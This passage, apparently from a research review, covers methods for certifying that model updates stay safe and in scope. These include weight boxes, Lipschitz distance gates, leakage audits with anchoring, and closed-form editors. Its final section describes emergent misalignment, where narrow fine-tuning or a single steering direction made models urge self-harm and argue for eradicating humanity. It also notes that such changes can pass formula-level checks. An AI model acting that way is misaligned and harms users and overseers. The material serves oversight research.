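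REASSURE can also work on a much larger network if the patch starts at a late layer. Fu and Li used it to correct the classification of 50 images in a version of the image classifier AlexNet with about 60 million parameters, and accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.3%. A patch that starts at a late layer acts in a region of the network's features, and, as with a refitted head, we can't tell from the formula which images fall in that region.

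### A box of acceptable weights

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) starts from the behavior an update must preserve, whereas repair starts from known errors. Its method searches for a region of weights in which every model meets a specification, such as 90% accuracy on an existing task. An update that ends inside the region meets the specification whatever data or algorithm produced it, even if an attacker chose the data. The region is usually a box, which gives each weight a lower and an upper limit.

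The team uses interval bound propagation to prove that every model in the box meets the specification. For a given input, the ranges of the first layer's weights determine a range for each number the layer computes. Those ranges determine the ranges in the next layer, and so on up to the logits. If the lowest possible logit for the right class is higher than the highest possible logit for any other class, every model in the box classifies that input correctly. The share of test inputs that pass this check is a guaranteed minimum accuracy on the test set for every model in the box. The method takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally.

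A larger box leaves more room for learning but lowers the guarantee. The search for a good box maximizes

size of the box + λ · (allowed error − worst-case error).

The search uses primal-dual optimization, alternating between adjusting the limits and adjusting λ, which rises when the box breaks the specification and falls when the box meets it with a margin. A count of correct answers has no useful gradient, so the search uses the probability of the correct class instead, but the final certificate still counts correct answers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the largest boxes were not the most useful, because late in the search the box grew mainly along weights that hardly affected the output. They therefore save several boxes during the search and choose among them in the next round of training.

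During training, a step called projection moves any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest limit. An auditor can later confirm compliance by checking that each weight is within its range, without knowing anything about the training.

The certificate also has to allow for sampling error, because the test inputs are only a sample. Hoeffding's inequality gives the correction as √(ln(1/β)/2N) for N examples and a probability β of being wrong. With β at 1%, the correction is 1.5 percentage points for 10,000 examples and 15 points for 100. The examples must be a random sample of the inputs the guarantee is meant to cover, and the developer can't reuse examples that were used to construct the box. This certificate covers every model in the box before any of them exists, whereas a statistical certificate from live traffic covers one finished candidate.

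### What the boxes allowed models to learn

In the first test, a small network with two convolutional layers learned the ten digits two at a time. In the hardest setting, where it had to tell apart all the digits seen so far, the method's accuracy was competitive with that of standard ways of reducing forgetting, which offer no guarantee.

However, the box can leave little room to learn the next task. In a version with only two pairs of digits, a network confined to an ordinary box reached 20% accuracy on the second pair. The team then used a sample of the second task's data to find the weights that mattered for it, froze 82.5% of the weights, and built the box from the rest. Accuracy on the second pair rose to 73%, although results varied widely between runs. A developer who can say beforehand what an update is for may therefore get the guarantee while losing much less accuracy on the new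 task.

For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the team trained a whole ResNet18 network on the first pair of classes, then tuned only the final linear layer. (An appendix describes a small multilayer classifier instead, but either way the layers that process the image stayed fixed.) The method was more accurate than its competitors at telling animals from vehicles as new kinds of each arrived, but its certified minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy they actually achieved.

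The language tests also left the large models unchanged. The team took frozen embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text, from five language models and trained a linear layer on them to detect hate speech in Jigsaw, a collection of online comments. It certified a box for accuracy on Jigsaw and then updated the layer on five other datasets. Accuracy on the new data was sometimes slightly lower than without the box, and the certificates often guaranteed that the classifier would keep a substantial part of its accuracy on Jigsaw. Results were similar for an English sentiment classifier that the team extended to other languages. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call the certified margins conservative. One reason is that the certificate is calculated from the worst weights in the box for each input separately, and no single model can be the worst for all inputs.

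A guaranteed minimum accuracy also loosely limits how much behavior can change. If the incumbent is right on 95% of inputs and the certificate guarantees 90%, the candidate may decide differently on up to 15%, by correcting the incumbent's errors on 5% and making new ones on another 10%. The team tested only accuracy, but the framework accepts other scores. A developer could treat the incumbent's own decisions as the right answers on inputs outside the declared scope, and the box would then limit leakage.

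### Why depth makes the bounds loose

A chain of twenty weights, each equal to 1, turns an input of 1 into an output of 1. If each weight can change by up to 10%, the output can be anything from 0.9²⁰, about 0.12, to 1.1²⁰, about 6.7. To guarantee that the output stays within 10% of its original value, each weight must change by less than half a percent.

That spread is real, and interval propagation adds to it by treating related numbers as independent. If a network subtracts a unit's value from itself, the result is always 0. But if the value is known only to lie between 0.9 and 1.1, interval propagation gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer.

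A change to an earlier layer passes through more of the network, so the search gives early weights the narrowest ranges. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in a deep enough network the early layers may be effectively frozen. The update then changes little except the last layers, and if it changes only the head, an auditor can already calculate its exact effect on every logged input. Even then, a regulator could use the box to approve updates in advance, certifying it once and letting the developer ship any number of updates inside it.

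### Staying within a proved distance

A simpler rule limits how far the weights move. A Lipschitz constant L bounds how fast a measured quantity can change, so moving the weights by a distance d changes the quantity by at most L·d. If the current model meets a requirement on that quantity by a margin m, every model less than m/L away meets it too. With a margin of 0.3 and L = 10, the weights can move by up to 0.03. These models form a ball around the current one, and checking that an update is inside it takes one distance calculation.

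In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) proposes two conditions for a gate that accepts or rejects updates to an AI system that keeps modifying itself. At step n, let δₙ be the share of unsafe updates that the gate accepts and tₙ the share of safe ones. The sum of all the δₙ should be finite, which leaves some chance that the system never accepts an unsafe update. The sum of the tₙ should be infinite, so that the system never stops accepting safe ones. Scrivens argues that gates which classify each proposed update as safe or unsafe can't meet both conditions.

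The argument assumes that safe and unsafe updates overlap in the features the classifier uses, which implies that tₙ ≤ C·δₙᵝ, where C is a constant and β is less than 1. If δₙ shrinks like 1/nᵖ for some p above 1, then under mild conditions the sum of tₙ is also finite, and the system almost surely stops improving. Scrivens acknowledges that if δₙ shrinks more slowly, like 1/(n ln²n), the total risk is still finite but the best possible classifier may go on accepting safe updates forever. Another theorem limits how many safe updates a classifier can accept in a finite run. For a million proposals, a total risk of 1, and safe and unsafe updates that follow bell curves with centers one standard deviation apart, the best classifier accepts about 87 safe updates. According to Scrivens, the distance rule accepts about 500,000.

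This argument depends mostly on the overlap assumption. A classifier could use distance from the safe model as a feature, and safe and unsafe updates don't overlap inside the ball because it contains no unsafe updates. The distance rule is a classifier that uses only this feature. The theorem therefore limits gates whose features can't separate safe from unsafe updates, which may include many real evaluations, but it doesn't show that classification must fail.

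The comparison also uses updates of different sizes for the classifiers and the distance rule. Scrivens's *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026) tested 18 classifiers on a 240-weight controller for a simulated robot. None met both conditions, even though some had 100% accuracy on their training data. Updates of the size used in that test have less than a one-in-a-million chance of falling inside the ball. The distance rule accepted all 500 proposals in its own test because they were about 30 times smaller. All 500 were safe, so a gate that accepted every update would have done just as well on that test.

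### The GPT-2 test

Scrivens then applied the rule to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, fitted with rank-4 adapters that had 147,456 trainable parameters. An update counted as safe if the model's perplexity on held-out text, a measure of how badly it predicts that text, stayed below twice its value after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model scored 16.3, so the limit was 32.6. All 50 random updates inside the ball were safe, as were 92 of 100 outside it. The rule therefore accepted 50 of 142 safe updates, or 35.2%.

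That percentage depends on how many changes Scrivens chose to test inside and outside the ball. With 500 inside and the same 100 outside, it would have been about 84%. Scrivens also capped the radius at 2.53, half the length of the adapter's weight vector, although the formula, the margin divided by the estimated constant, gives about 97. Perplexity hardly changed inside that much smaller ball.

The guarantee is conditional because the Lipschitz constant is an estimate. Scrivens measured how fast perplexity changed along 100 random directions and multiplied the result by five for safety. In 147,456 dimensions, the slope along a random direction is typically only about 1/384 of the steepest slope, since 384 is the square root of 147,456. Testing 100 directions and multiplying by five doesn't make up the difference. Training also follows the slope of its own loss rather than moving in random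 directions.

Scrivens derives a proved constant for adapters from the sizes of a transformer's weight matrices, but it allows very little movement. Scrivens calculates that the ball has room for about 3.5 gradient steps on GPT-2 and 2.3 on a model with the dimensions of a 7-billion-parameter one. Even these figures look too high, because the derivation in the appendix multiplies each layer's constant by the most that later layers can amplify a change, and the listed radii leave this factor out. Each radius equals 0.3 divided by the product of the number of layers and the layer's own constant. If each of the eleven layers after GPT-2's first could double a change, including the factor would shrink the first layer's radius 2,048-fold.

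Scrivens claims an unconditional guarantee only for networks of up to 17,408 parameters. These networks steer a simulated robot around obstacles on a fixed set of routes. For the largest network, the proved constant was more than 700 times the estimated one, so the ball was smaller by the same factor.

### Who supplies the safe starting point?

The distance rule can't show that the starting model is safe or how large its margin is. Both have to come from what Scrivens calls an oracle, a resource-intensive test or proof that settles whether a model is safe. If the oracle is wrong about the starting model, every model in the ball may share the fault.

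Staying inside the ball also does not allow endless improvement. The theorem used to support endless improvement counts accepted updates, and there could be infinitely many of these while the model moves back and forth inside the same ball. To move beyond it, Scrivens goes to the edge of the ball, runs the oracle again, and draws a new ball around the new model. The system can then move any distance in principle, but only if it keeps passing the kind of test that the distance rule was meant to replace.

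The margin may also run out. When Scrivens trained a simulated arm to reach targets among obstacles, the margin fell from 0.046 to 0.001 over ten balls, and the reward stopped improving after the sixth. In a version without obstacles, the margin grew as the arm improved, but there "safe" meant earning more than a minimum reward, so any increase in reward counted as added safety. In one of five runs with obstacles, the gate accepted six unsafe updates out of 400. It would have rejected them if the Lipschitz constant had been valid, so the estimate was presumably too low.

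The largest test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7.6 billion parameters, which Scrivens fine-tuned with adapters for 200 steps. The gate accepted 158 steps on distance alone. The other 42 left the current ball and triggered a new safety check with ten adversarial prompts, which the model passed every time. In a second run with 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 checks and was still failing at the end, with a score of 98%. The gate used the same distance rule in both runs, so the good result in the first was largely due to an easy check.

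The meaning of "margin" is also unclear here. Scrivens set it to 1.0, apparently the share of prompts that the model passed. But if the model must pass every prompt, even a perfect score leaves no margin.

### The specification problem

All these methods need the desired behavior written as a property that a computer can check. Provable repair and REASSURE need linear inequalities on the outputs for specified inputs. The box needs a score that the developer can average over examples, and the distance rule needs a number that changes smoothly with the weights and has a known limit.

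Collision avoidance is well suited to this. Fu and Li express the rule "if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, advise strong right" as ranges for two distances and an angle, plus the requirement that one output be at least as large as the other four. "Do not flatter the user" can't be expressed this way, because no simple boundary encloses the conversations in which flattery is possible, and no inequality between logits defines flattery.

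A developer can specify a measurable substitute for the behavior itself. She could list harmful prompts and require that a refusal word get the highest score as the first token of the reply, but the model might refuse in its first sentence and comply in its second. She could have another model grade replies for flattery, but the guarantee would cover the grader's scores, including its mistakes. The bound would also have to hold through every token of the reply. GPT-2's perplexity limit is a substitute too, and a model could become abusive without getting worse at predicting ordinary text.

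Someone also has to think of the property. OpenAI, for example, wasn't tracking sycophancy in its deployment evaluations when it released the GPT-4o update. A developer can avoid having to foresee each harm by requiring the candidate model to make the same decisions as the current one on all inputs outside the declared scope, but this would also rule out unforeseen improvements. The requirement is clear for a classifier but much less clear for open-ended chat, where the same model can give substantively different replies to the same prompt.

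## How far do real updates spread beyond their declared scope?

Updates trained in the usual way change many decisions outside the developer's declared scope, often more than they change inside it. The main evidence comes from Usama and Qadir, who produced 256 variants of updates to six language models and counted the decisions that changed. They included the closed-form editors MEMIT and AlphaEdit, so their tests also compare how well updates calculated by formula and trained updates stay in scope.

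### What counts as leakage

Before training, the developer fixes the scope with a rule (such as "medical questions"), a description that a fixed judge model applies, or a score with a threshold. Leakage is the share of decisions that change outside that scope. It would be zero if she declared all traffic in scope, so it means little unless she also reports how much traffic the scope covers. Usama and Qadir also report containment, the share of all changed decisions that fall inside the scope.

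Leakage counts changes outside an update's declared scope, whether or not they are improvements. If a medical update also corrects some legal answers, those corrections add to the total.

Rounding differences between batches of requests can change close decisions even without an update. When Usama and Qadir reran the unchanged models in different batches, 0.71% of decisions changed for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.95% for Llama 3.1 8B. They call this rate the self-disagreement floor. It ranged from about 0.4% to 1.2% across the six models, and no test of raw decisions can certify leakage below it. Nearly all of the changes were in close decisions. Among the more than 90% of decisions where the incumbent had a clear lead, at most 0.04% changed.

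### Why a limit on total change is the wrong test

A useful update has to change decisions inside its scope. In the example from the first section, these intended changes alone came to 2.1% of all decisions, so a 2% limit on total change would reject that update even if it changed nothing else. For a medical update to the same model, the changes in scope came to 4.1% of all decisions. A limit high enough to allow that update would also allow one that changed nothing in scope and 5% of the decisions outside its scope.

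Total change is still useful for checking that an update hasn't made a model worse. Where two models give the same answer, they are equally right or wrong, so accuracy can't fall by more than the share of inputs on which they disagree. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) introduces a test called DISCERN based on this fact. If the models disagree on less than 1% of traffic, DISCERN certifies, without any labeled answers, that accuracy has fallen by less than 1 percentage point. If they disagree more often, people label only a sample of the disagreements. Among replayed audits of updates that were within the tolerance, 56% needed no labels. Those with too much disagreement for a label-free certificate needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labeled every input.

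An update can change a tenth of a model's legal answers and still pass DISCERN if it corrects as many answers as it makes wrong, so DISCERN is not a test for leakage.

### Certifying leakage one input at a time

An auditor can measure leakage without labels by running the original and updated models on inputs from outside the scope and checking whether their decisions differ. The number of inputs she needs depends partly on whether she may stop early.

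Suppose an auditor wants to show that leakage is below 2%, with at most a 5% risk of certifying an update that fails. If leakage were exactly 2%, the chance of seeing no change in n inputs would be 0.98ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 149. She can therefore certify the update if 149 inputs show no change, provided she chose that number beforehand. In practice, auditors watch the results come in and stop when they look good, which gives a bad update many chances to pass by luck. Usama and Qadir simulated updates with leakage of exactly 2% and recomputed a standard fixed-sample bound after every five inputs, and a third of the updates passed at some point.

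Their own test works like a series of fair bets. The auditor starts with 1 unit of money and bets on whether each input will show a change, at odds that would be fair if leakage were 2%. She certifies the update when her money reaches 20. If leakage really is 2%, she has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever getting there, however often she looks and whenever she stops. (The procedure bets against every higher rate in the same way.)

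She doesn't know the true rate, so she spreads her first unit evenly over all possible rates q from 0 to 1. The average of (1 − q)ᵗ over those rates is 1/(t + 1), so after t inputs without a change she has

1 / ((t + 1) · 0.98ᵗ).

This first reaches 20 at t = 451, so if she sees no change in 451 unlabeled inputs, she can certify leakage below 2% with 95% confidence. If the tolerance is fixed beforehand, a version that places half the money on zero leakage needs only 172 inputs.

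She loses money on every change she sees, so the test takes longer as leakage approaches the limit. In the simulations, the median number of inputs needed to certify leakage below 2% was 2,340 for updates with 1% leakage and 10,350 for updates with 1.5% leakage. False certificates were rare. Of the updates with exactly 2% leakage, 0.05% passed the main test and 3.3% passed the quicker one.

The guarantee requires a random sample of real traffic that the developer has not used to train or choose the candidate. A developer who audits four candidates and ships the best must divide the 5% risk by four. If traffic changes after the audit and some out-of-scope inputs become up to three times as common, the share of traffic with changes outside the scope can at most triple.

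### Four updates and where they acted

The main experiments used 34,136 multiple-choice and classification queries from eleven domains, including medicine, law, science and news. A model's decision was the answer letter it gave the highest probability. Usama and Qadir set aside 30% of the queries for use during training and audited on the rest. They kept half of the audit queries untouched until the end to check whether the results held up.

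The four updates resemble ordinary business requests. The medical and legal updates each used 2,000 exam or case-law questions. The news update taught the model a company rule to file science and technology stories under business. The fact update changed 400 facts to false ones. The table shows results, in percent, for low-rank adapters trained in the usual way. The last column gives the change in accuracy on out-of-scope queries, in percentage points.

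| Model | Update | Traffic in scope | Changed in scope | Leakage | Containment | Accuracy outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Medical | 18.4 | 22.1 | 9.9 | 33.5 | +1.1 |
| | Legal | 11.1 | 24.2 | 9.5 | 24.0 | +0.2 |
| | News | 8.9 | 23.7 | 21.8 | 9.7 | −10.5 |
| | Facts | 2.2 | 87.6 | 98.1 | 1.9 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medical | 18.4 | 23.8 | 15.9 | 25.2 | +0.8 |
| | Legal | 11.1 | 35.9 | 15.6 | 22.3 | −0.5 |
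| | News | 8.9 | 25.4 | 30.5 | 7.6 | −11.0 |
| | Facts | 2.2 | 91.9 | 81.3 | 2.4 | −52.0 |

Over all runs, only about 7–36% of the decisions changed by the medical, legal and news updates were in scope. Even this share, called containment, overstates how well the updates were targeted, because an update that changed decisions at random would have a containment equal to the scope's share of traffic. The news update's containment was barely above this random baseline on Qwen (9.7% against 8.9%) and below it on Llama.

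Average accuracy did not reveal the medical and legal leakage. Accuracy outside the scope moved by at most 1.3 points, while 7–13% of the decisions there switched between right and wrong. The Qwen medical update changed about 12% of all decisions, two thirds of them outside medicine. Given enough labels, DISCERN should pass it, since accuracy rose both inside and outside the scope. Ten fine-tuned models published by other developers also differed from their base models on 6–14% of decisions, while accuracy moved by at most 1.7 points. One of them, adapted to Russian, changed 14.1% of decisions on English queries.

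In the two worst updates, the models learned a simpler rule than the one intended. In the news data, science and technology was always option D and business was always option C, and more than 80% of the out-of-scope changes were switches to C. When Usama and Qadir shuffled the options during training, leakage fell from 21.8% to 7.9% on Qwen and from 30.5% to 11.4% on Llama, and the intended change remained intact. In the fact update, every target was an answer that the model treated as false, so the model learned to avoid answers it treated as true. Qwen's out-of-scope accuracy fell to 7.6%, well below the 28.6% expected from guessing. Adding 400 true facts to the training data cut leakage to 12.1% on Qwen and 32.1% on Llama, but also weakened the intended change.

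A judge model that rated how well each input matched the scope description did about as well as chance at predicting which out-of-scope decisions would change, and so did a measure of similarity to the training data. For the medical and legal updates, the incumbent's uncertainty was a good predictor, because close decisions changed far more often than confident ones. A pilot run with a quarter of the training steps predicted the changes well for seven of the eight combinations of model and update. But the changes were so widespread that a developer who wanted at most 5% leakage would have had to declare 19–40% of traffic in scope.

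### Leakage and KL divergence

Across all 256 variants, leakage closely followed the average KL divergence between candidate and incumbent on out-of-scope inputs, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Part of the reason is that an update can change the decision on an input only if the divergence there is at least g²/2, where g is the gap in probability between the incumbent's top answer and the runner-up. If the top answer leads by 80% to 20%, g is 0.6 and the divergence must be at least 0.18. The share of out-of-scope inputs that meet this condition is therefore an upper bound on leakage, and it was never more than 4.6 times the observed leakage.

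The correlation of 0.94 is across variants whose leakage ranged from about 1% to 98%. Certification depends on much smaller differences, and among variants that leaked less than 6% the correlation was 0.74. Variants with an average divergence between 0.01 and 0.03 leaked from 1.4% to 5.2%. The upper bound ranked these low-leakage variants better, with a correlation of 0.89, because it also accounts for which inputs diverge. A developer can compute the bound on her own queries before the audit. Of the 99 variants with a bound below 10% on those queries, 93 later leaked less than 5%.

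Nobody seems to have replicated the study, and other evidence on KL divergence is mixed. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for signals that would predict which correct answers would become wrong after real releases, such as Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. KL divergence helped most often on harder mathematics and code. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence was the strongest signal, and no signal was best for every release. They report that earlier researchers disagree about whether KL divergence reliably predicts forgetting.

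These findings are compatible with the 0.94 correlation. Usama and Qadir compared averages across updates to see how many decisions changed, while Sheng and Lu compared individual answers within one update to see which would become wrong. An overseer can use average divergence to judge which of two candidates probably leaks more, but can't rely on it to find the answers that have gone wrong.

### Anchoring an update to the incumbent

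The usual ways of making an update gentler did not reduce leakage enough. Usama and Qadir tried penalizing the size of the weight change, which is similar to the distance limits in the previous section. With this penalty, leakage was still 6.7% for the medical update and 10.8% for the news update on Qwen, and 13.5% and 20.4% on Llama. Shrinking a finished adapter to a quarter of its strength reduced leakage to between 4.4% and 7.5%, but the news update lost about half of its intended effect. A penalty on KL divergence over the training prompts reduced leakage to certifiable levels only when it was strong enough to remove nearly all of the news update's effect and much of the medical gain.

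What worked was to penalize divergence on the inputs that ought to stay the same. The developer collects unlabeled prompts from ordinary traffic and trains on

task loss + β · average KL(incumbent ‖ candidate) on those prompts.

Usama and Qadir call this anchoring. The penalty is an old technique that researchers have used to keep successive models consistent. The table shows leakage in percent without and with anchoring for three kinds of training. In full fine-tuning every weight can change, and the reinforcement learning runs rewarded the model for choosing the target answer.

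| Training method | Qwen medical | Qwen news | Llama medical | Llama news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 9.9 → 1.4 | 21.8 → 1.1 | 15.9 → 2.5 | 30.5 → 2.0 |
| Full fine-tuning, small steps | 6.1 → 1.7 | 15.4 → 1.6 | 12.8 → 2.8 | 22.7 → 2.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5.0 → 2.2 | 19.7 → 1.5 | 13.8 → 4.3 | 27.3 → 2.0 |

Eleven of the twelve anchored candidates in the table, all but the one at 4.3%, were certified for leakage below 5%. Ten of them needed between 450 and 2,225 unlabeled inputs, and the Qwen news adapter received a stricter 2% certificate after 2,325. None of the twelve unanchored candidates was certified. On the untouched half of the audit queries, twelve of thirteen anchored candidates passed, including models with 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Three of those twelve had medical gains too small to distinguish from zero, so their certificates may cover updates that had no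 benefit.

Anchoring preserved the news rule almost completely but reduced the small medical gain on Qwen. In a larger test, unanchored adapters gained 2.8 points on medical questions, while anchored ones gained 1.5 to 2.2. The anchor prompts have to resemble the traffic they protect. Multiple-choice questions from unrelated datasets worked nearly as well as questions from the same pool, while general chat text hardly helped. The training steps also have to be small. With full fine-tuning at a learning rate ten times higher, anchored updates still leaked 12–20%. For Mistral-7B, no anchored version could reliably qualify for a 5% certificate.

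A developer can avoid leakage altogether by keeping both models and sending only in-scope inputs to the new one. The judge model sorting the inputs recognized only 63–77% of in-scope inputs, so this setup lost 10–25% of the intended change.

### Closed-form edits compared with trained ones

Usama and Qadir also made the 400 fact changes in a single batch with MEMIT, and again with AlphaEdit. The table compares the results, in percent, with those of trained adapters. The edit gain is how much more often the model chose the new answer on rephrased questions. Neighboring facts are questions about other subjects with the same relation and options. Their answers should not change.

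| Model | Method | Edit gain | Leakage | Neighboring facts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT | 56.0 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| | AlphaEdit | 56.8 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| | Adapter with true facts | 29.3 | 12.1 | 30.3 |
| | Same, anchored | 25.1 | 2.8 | 29.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MEMIT | 69.1 | 14.2 | 16.4 |
| | MEMIT, stronger protection | 73.4 | 7.7 | 12.7 |
| | AlphaEdit | 62.5 | 18.2 | 23.3 |
| | Adapter with true facts | 45.9 | 32.1 | 48.3 |
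| | Same, anchored | 50.2 | 5.7 | 42.3 |

On Qwen, both editors were certified at 5%, produced an intended change about twice as large as the anchored adapter's, and left most neighboring facts alone. On Llama, the same formulas leaked 7.7–18.2%, and no version could be certified at 5%. Part of the difference came from how heavily the formula weights old associations. Giving them four times as much weight in MEMIT nearly halved its leakage on Llama and slightly improved the edit. AlphaEdit leaked more than MEMIT on both models, although its projection is meant to protect existing knowledge. The Llama result fits Yang and colleagues' finding that the projection removes almost nothing at its default threshold.

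In these experiments, a closed form was neither necessary nor sufficient for an update to stay in scope. The exact calculation covers only the edited layers' outputs, while leakage depends on how the rest of the network processes them. Anchoring penalizes divergence in the final answers, but no formula gives the resulting weights or their effect, so the evidence that an anchored update stayed in scope comes entirely from measuring the finished candidate. The editors still beat ordinary training by a wide margin on both models at the task they were designed for.

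The comparison covers one batch of edits and the study's own versions of the two editors, but not refitted heads or linearized models. Balachandran provides some evidence on heads from 715 pairs of classifiers that differed only in the output layer. Harmless changes, such as retraining on 90% of the data or storing the weights less precisely, typically altered at most 0.05% of decisions. Retraining with 30% of the labels wrong altered 1.5%. Halving the rank of the head's weight matrix, which an engineer might do to save computation, altered 15% and cut accuracy by 14 points. Fine-tuned adapters, by comparison, altered up to 31%. The harmless head updates were not meant to change anything, so they don't show how far a head update with a real purpose would spread.

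### Small groups inside a good average

Neighboring facts made up only 3.6% of the audit traffic, so an update could change every one of them and still leak less than 5% overall. The anchored Qwen adapter trained with true facts changed 29.8% of the neighboring facts but still received a 5% certificate, with 2.8% leakage. An anchored adapter trained only on false facts changed 89% of them, with 5.3% leakage overall.

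Usama and Qadir recommend certifying each important group separately and dividing the permitted risk of error among the groups, but the division isn't always necessary. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, test whether a candidate model is worse than the incumbent on any of several predefined groups, and keep the incumbent unless the candidate passes every test. A candidate that is unacceptable for one group can be accepted only if that group's test wrongly passes it, so allowing a 5% risk of error in each test is enough to keep the overall risk of accepting an unacceptable candidate to 5%.

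The burden of proof matters much more. Zhang and colleagues simulated a candidate that was slightly worse than the tolerance allowed for one of 32 groups, with 512 test examples per group. A rule that released the candidate unless the data clearly showed harm let it through in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for a rule that required the data to show every group was within tolerance. The second rule needs a lot of data. In the team's experiments with a public digit dataset, there were too few examples to certify any candidate, so the procedure kept the incumbent every time.

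Both methods need someone to name the groups beforehand. If nobody had checked neighboring facts, the certificate for the Qwen adapter would have looked satisfactory.

### Several updates in a row

Small amounts of leakage can add up. If the final model in a series differs from the original on an input outside every declared scope, at least one update must have changed the decision there. The total drift outside all the scopes therefore can't exceed the sum of the leakage from each update. With a 5% limit per update, this bound reaches 100% after 20 updates, so it no longer limits the drift.

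Actual drift can be much lower than the sum of the individual limits, because updates tend to change the same close decisions and sometimes change them back. Usama and Qadir applied the medical, legal, news and fact updates in turn. After four unanchored updates, Qwen differed from its original on 19.0% of decisions outside all the scopes, and Llama on 41.1%. After four anchored updates, the figures were 4.3% and 5.8%. For the anchored series, adding up the individual certificates gave limits of 12.0% for Qwen and 17.6% for Llama, while comparing the last model directly with the first gave limits of 5.2% and 6.8%. An auditor who keeps a copy of the original model can therefore get a much tighter limit than one who keeps only the certificates.

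DISCERN keeps the chance of ever issuing a false verdict below a fixed level, even over an unlimited series of updates. Balachandran does this by allowing a smaller risk of error for each successive audit. The guarantee does not limit the total loss in accuracy, because each correct verdict still permits a small loss. With a tolerance of 1 point, 20 certified updates could lower accuracy by nearly 20 points.

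### From answer letters to conversation

A model's chosen letter and its written answer don't always agree, so Usama and Qadir also had the models answer 3,000 out-of-scope multiple-choice questions in their own words. Unanchored adapters changed 9–35% of the answers, and anchored ones changed 1.6–3.4%. Five of the six anchored adapters received a 5% certificate with the main test, and all six did with the quicker one.

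Short factual answers to open questions were harder to preserve. Re-batching the unchanged models altered the substance of about 5% of these answers. Unanchored medical and news adapters altered 31–61%, while accuracy moved by at most about 5 points. Anchoring on multiple-choice questions lowered the altered share to 10–26%, and adding free-form prompts to the anchors lowered it to 9–21%, still well above the 5% from re-batching. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on those problems by 8.1 points and leaked only 3.4% on multiple-choice questions, but altered 36% of its factual answers.

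Certification is impossible in open-ended chat because the floor is too high. Re-batching alone changed the substance of 11–21% of replies. Unanchored updates changed 40–51%, and anchored updates changed 23–25% on Qwen and 28–36% on Llama for the versions anchored only on multiple-choice questions. Another language model judged whether two replies had the same substance, and Usama and Qadir did not check its judgments against people's.

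They suggest using software that gives the same result however requests are batched. That would remove the changes caused by batching, but probably not the underlying sensitivity to small changes. With identical batches, adding a tiny random adapter changed the substance of 23% of Qwen's replies and 28% of Llama's. Any update, even a small and harmless one, might do the same, so a guarantee for chat may need to cover a coarser decision, such as whether the model refuses a request. On 720 unsafe prompts, the unanchored medical adapters changed that decision 1.4–2.1% of the time, compared with 0.3–1.0% for re-batching. Anchoring made no measurable difference.

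## Can a small and simple update carry a broad or hidden change?

A small and simple update can carry a broad or hidden change. Low rank, a small norm and a short formula all describe the change to the weights, and none of them limits how many inputs the change affects. In Usama and Qadir's tests, a tiny, random, untrained adapter altered about a quarter of chat replies. Fine-tuning can produce updates of equally low rank that make replies more harmful. A simple update may still be easier to audit, because there is less to read.

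### One direction that every later layer reads

A rank-one update, such as a ROME edit, adds the product of two vectors, b·aᵀ, to a weight matrix. It shifts the layer's output along b, in proportion to how much the input overlaps with a. All the later layers receive this shift, and attention can carry it to other tokens. If a overlaps with something most inputs share, the update affects most of them.

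Small changes to many weights can also add up to a large change in a score. Suppose a linear head has 4,096 features, each either 1 or −1, and an update changes every weight for one option by 0.001, with signs that match a particular pattern of features. The update has a length of 0.064. For an input with the matching pattern, it raises the option's score by 4.1, enough to turn an even choice between two options into 98 to 2. So the distance limits described earlier need a valid rate of change as well as a distance.

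Experiments on real models show that adding a single direction to a model's internal activity can make it behave harmfully. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) broke GPT-4o's internal activity down into 2.1 million components, each with its own direction, and looked for the ones that control harmful behavior. Adding a multiple of the direction for one component, called the "toxic persona", to every token at one middle layer made the ordinary GPT-4o give malicious replies. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) did the same with four open-weight models and reached misalignment rates of up to 62%.

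Adding a fixed vector to a layer's output is the same as changing the layer's bias, a list of constants. Anyone could write such an update as a one-line formula and check the new weights exactly, but still not see from the formula that the update had made the model malicious.

### Narrow training that spreads

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning on a narrow task can cause a similar change. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary coding requests answered with insecure code, and none of the examples mentioned the security flaws. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then responded to prompts unrelated to programming by telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and arguing for eradicating humanity. This effect, which Paulo and colleagues produced with bad career advice, is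 called emergent misalignment.

In the usual test, a model answers eight open-ended questions many times, and a second language model grades the replies. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports Betley and colleagues' rates of misaligned replies as roughly 20% for GPT-4o, about 50% for the later GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Other fine-tuning data can have a stronger effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned replies from 0 to 40.7%.

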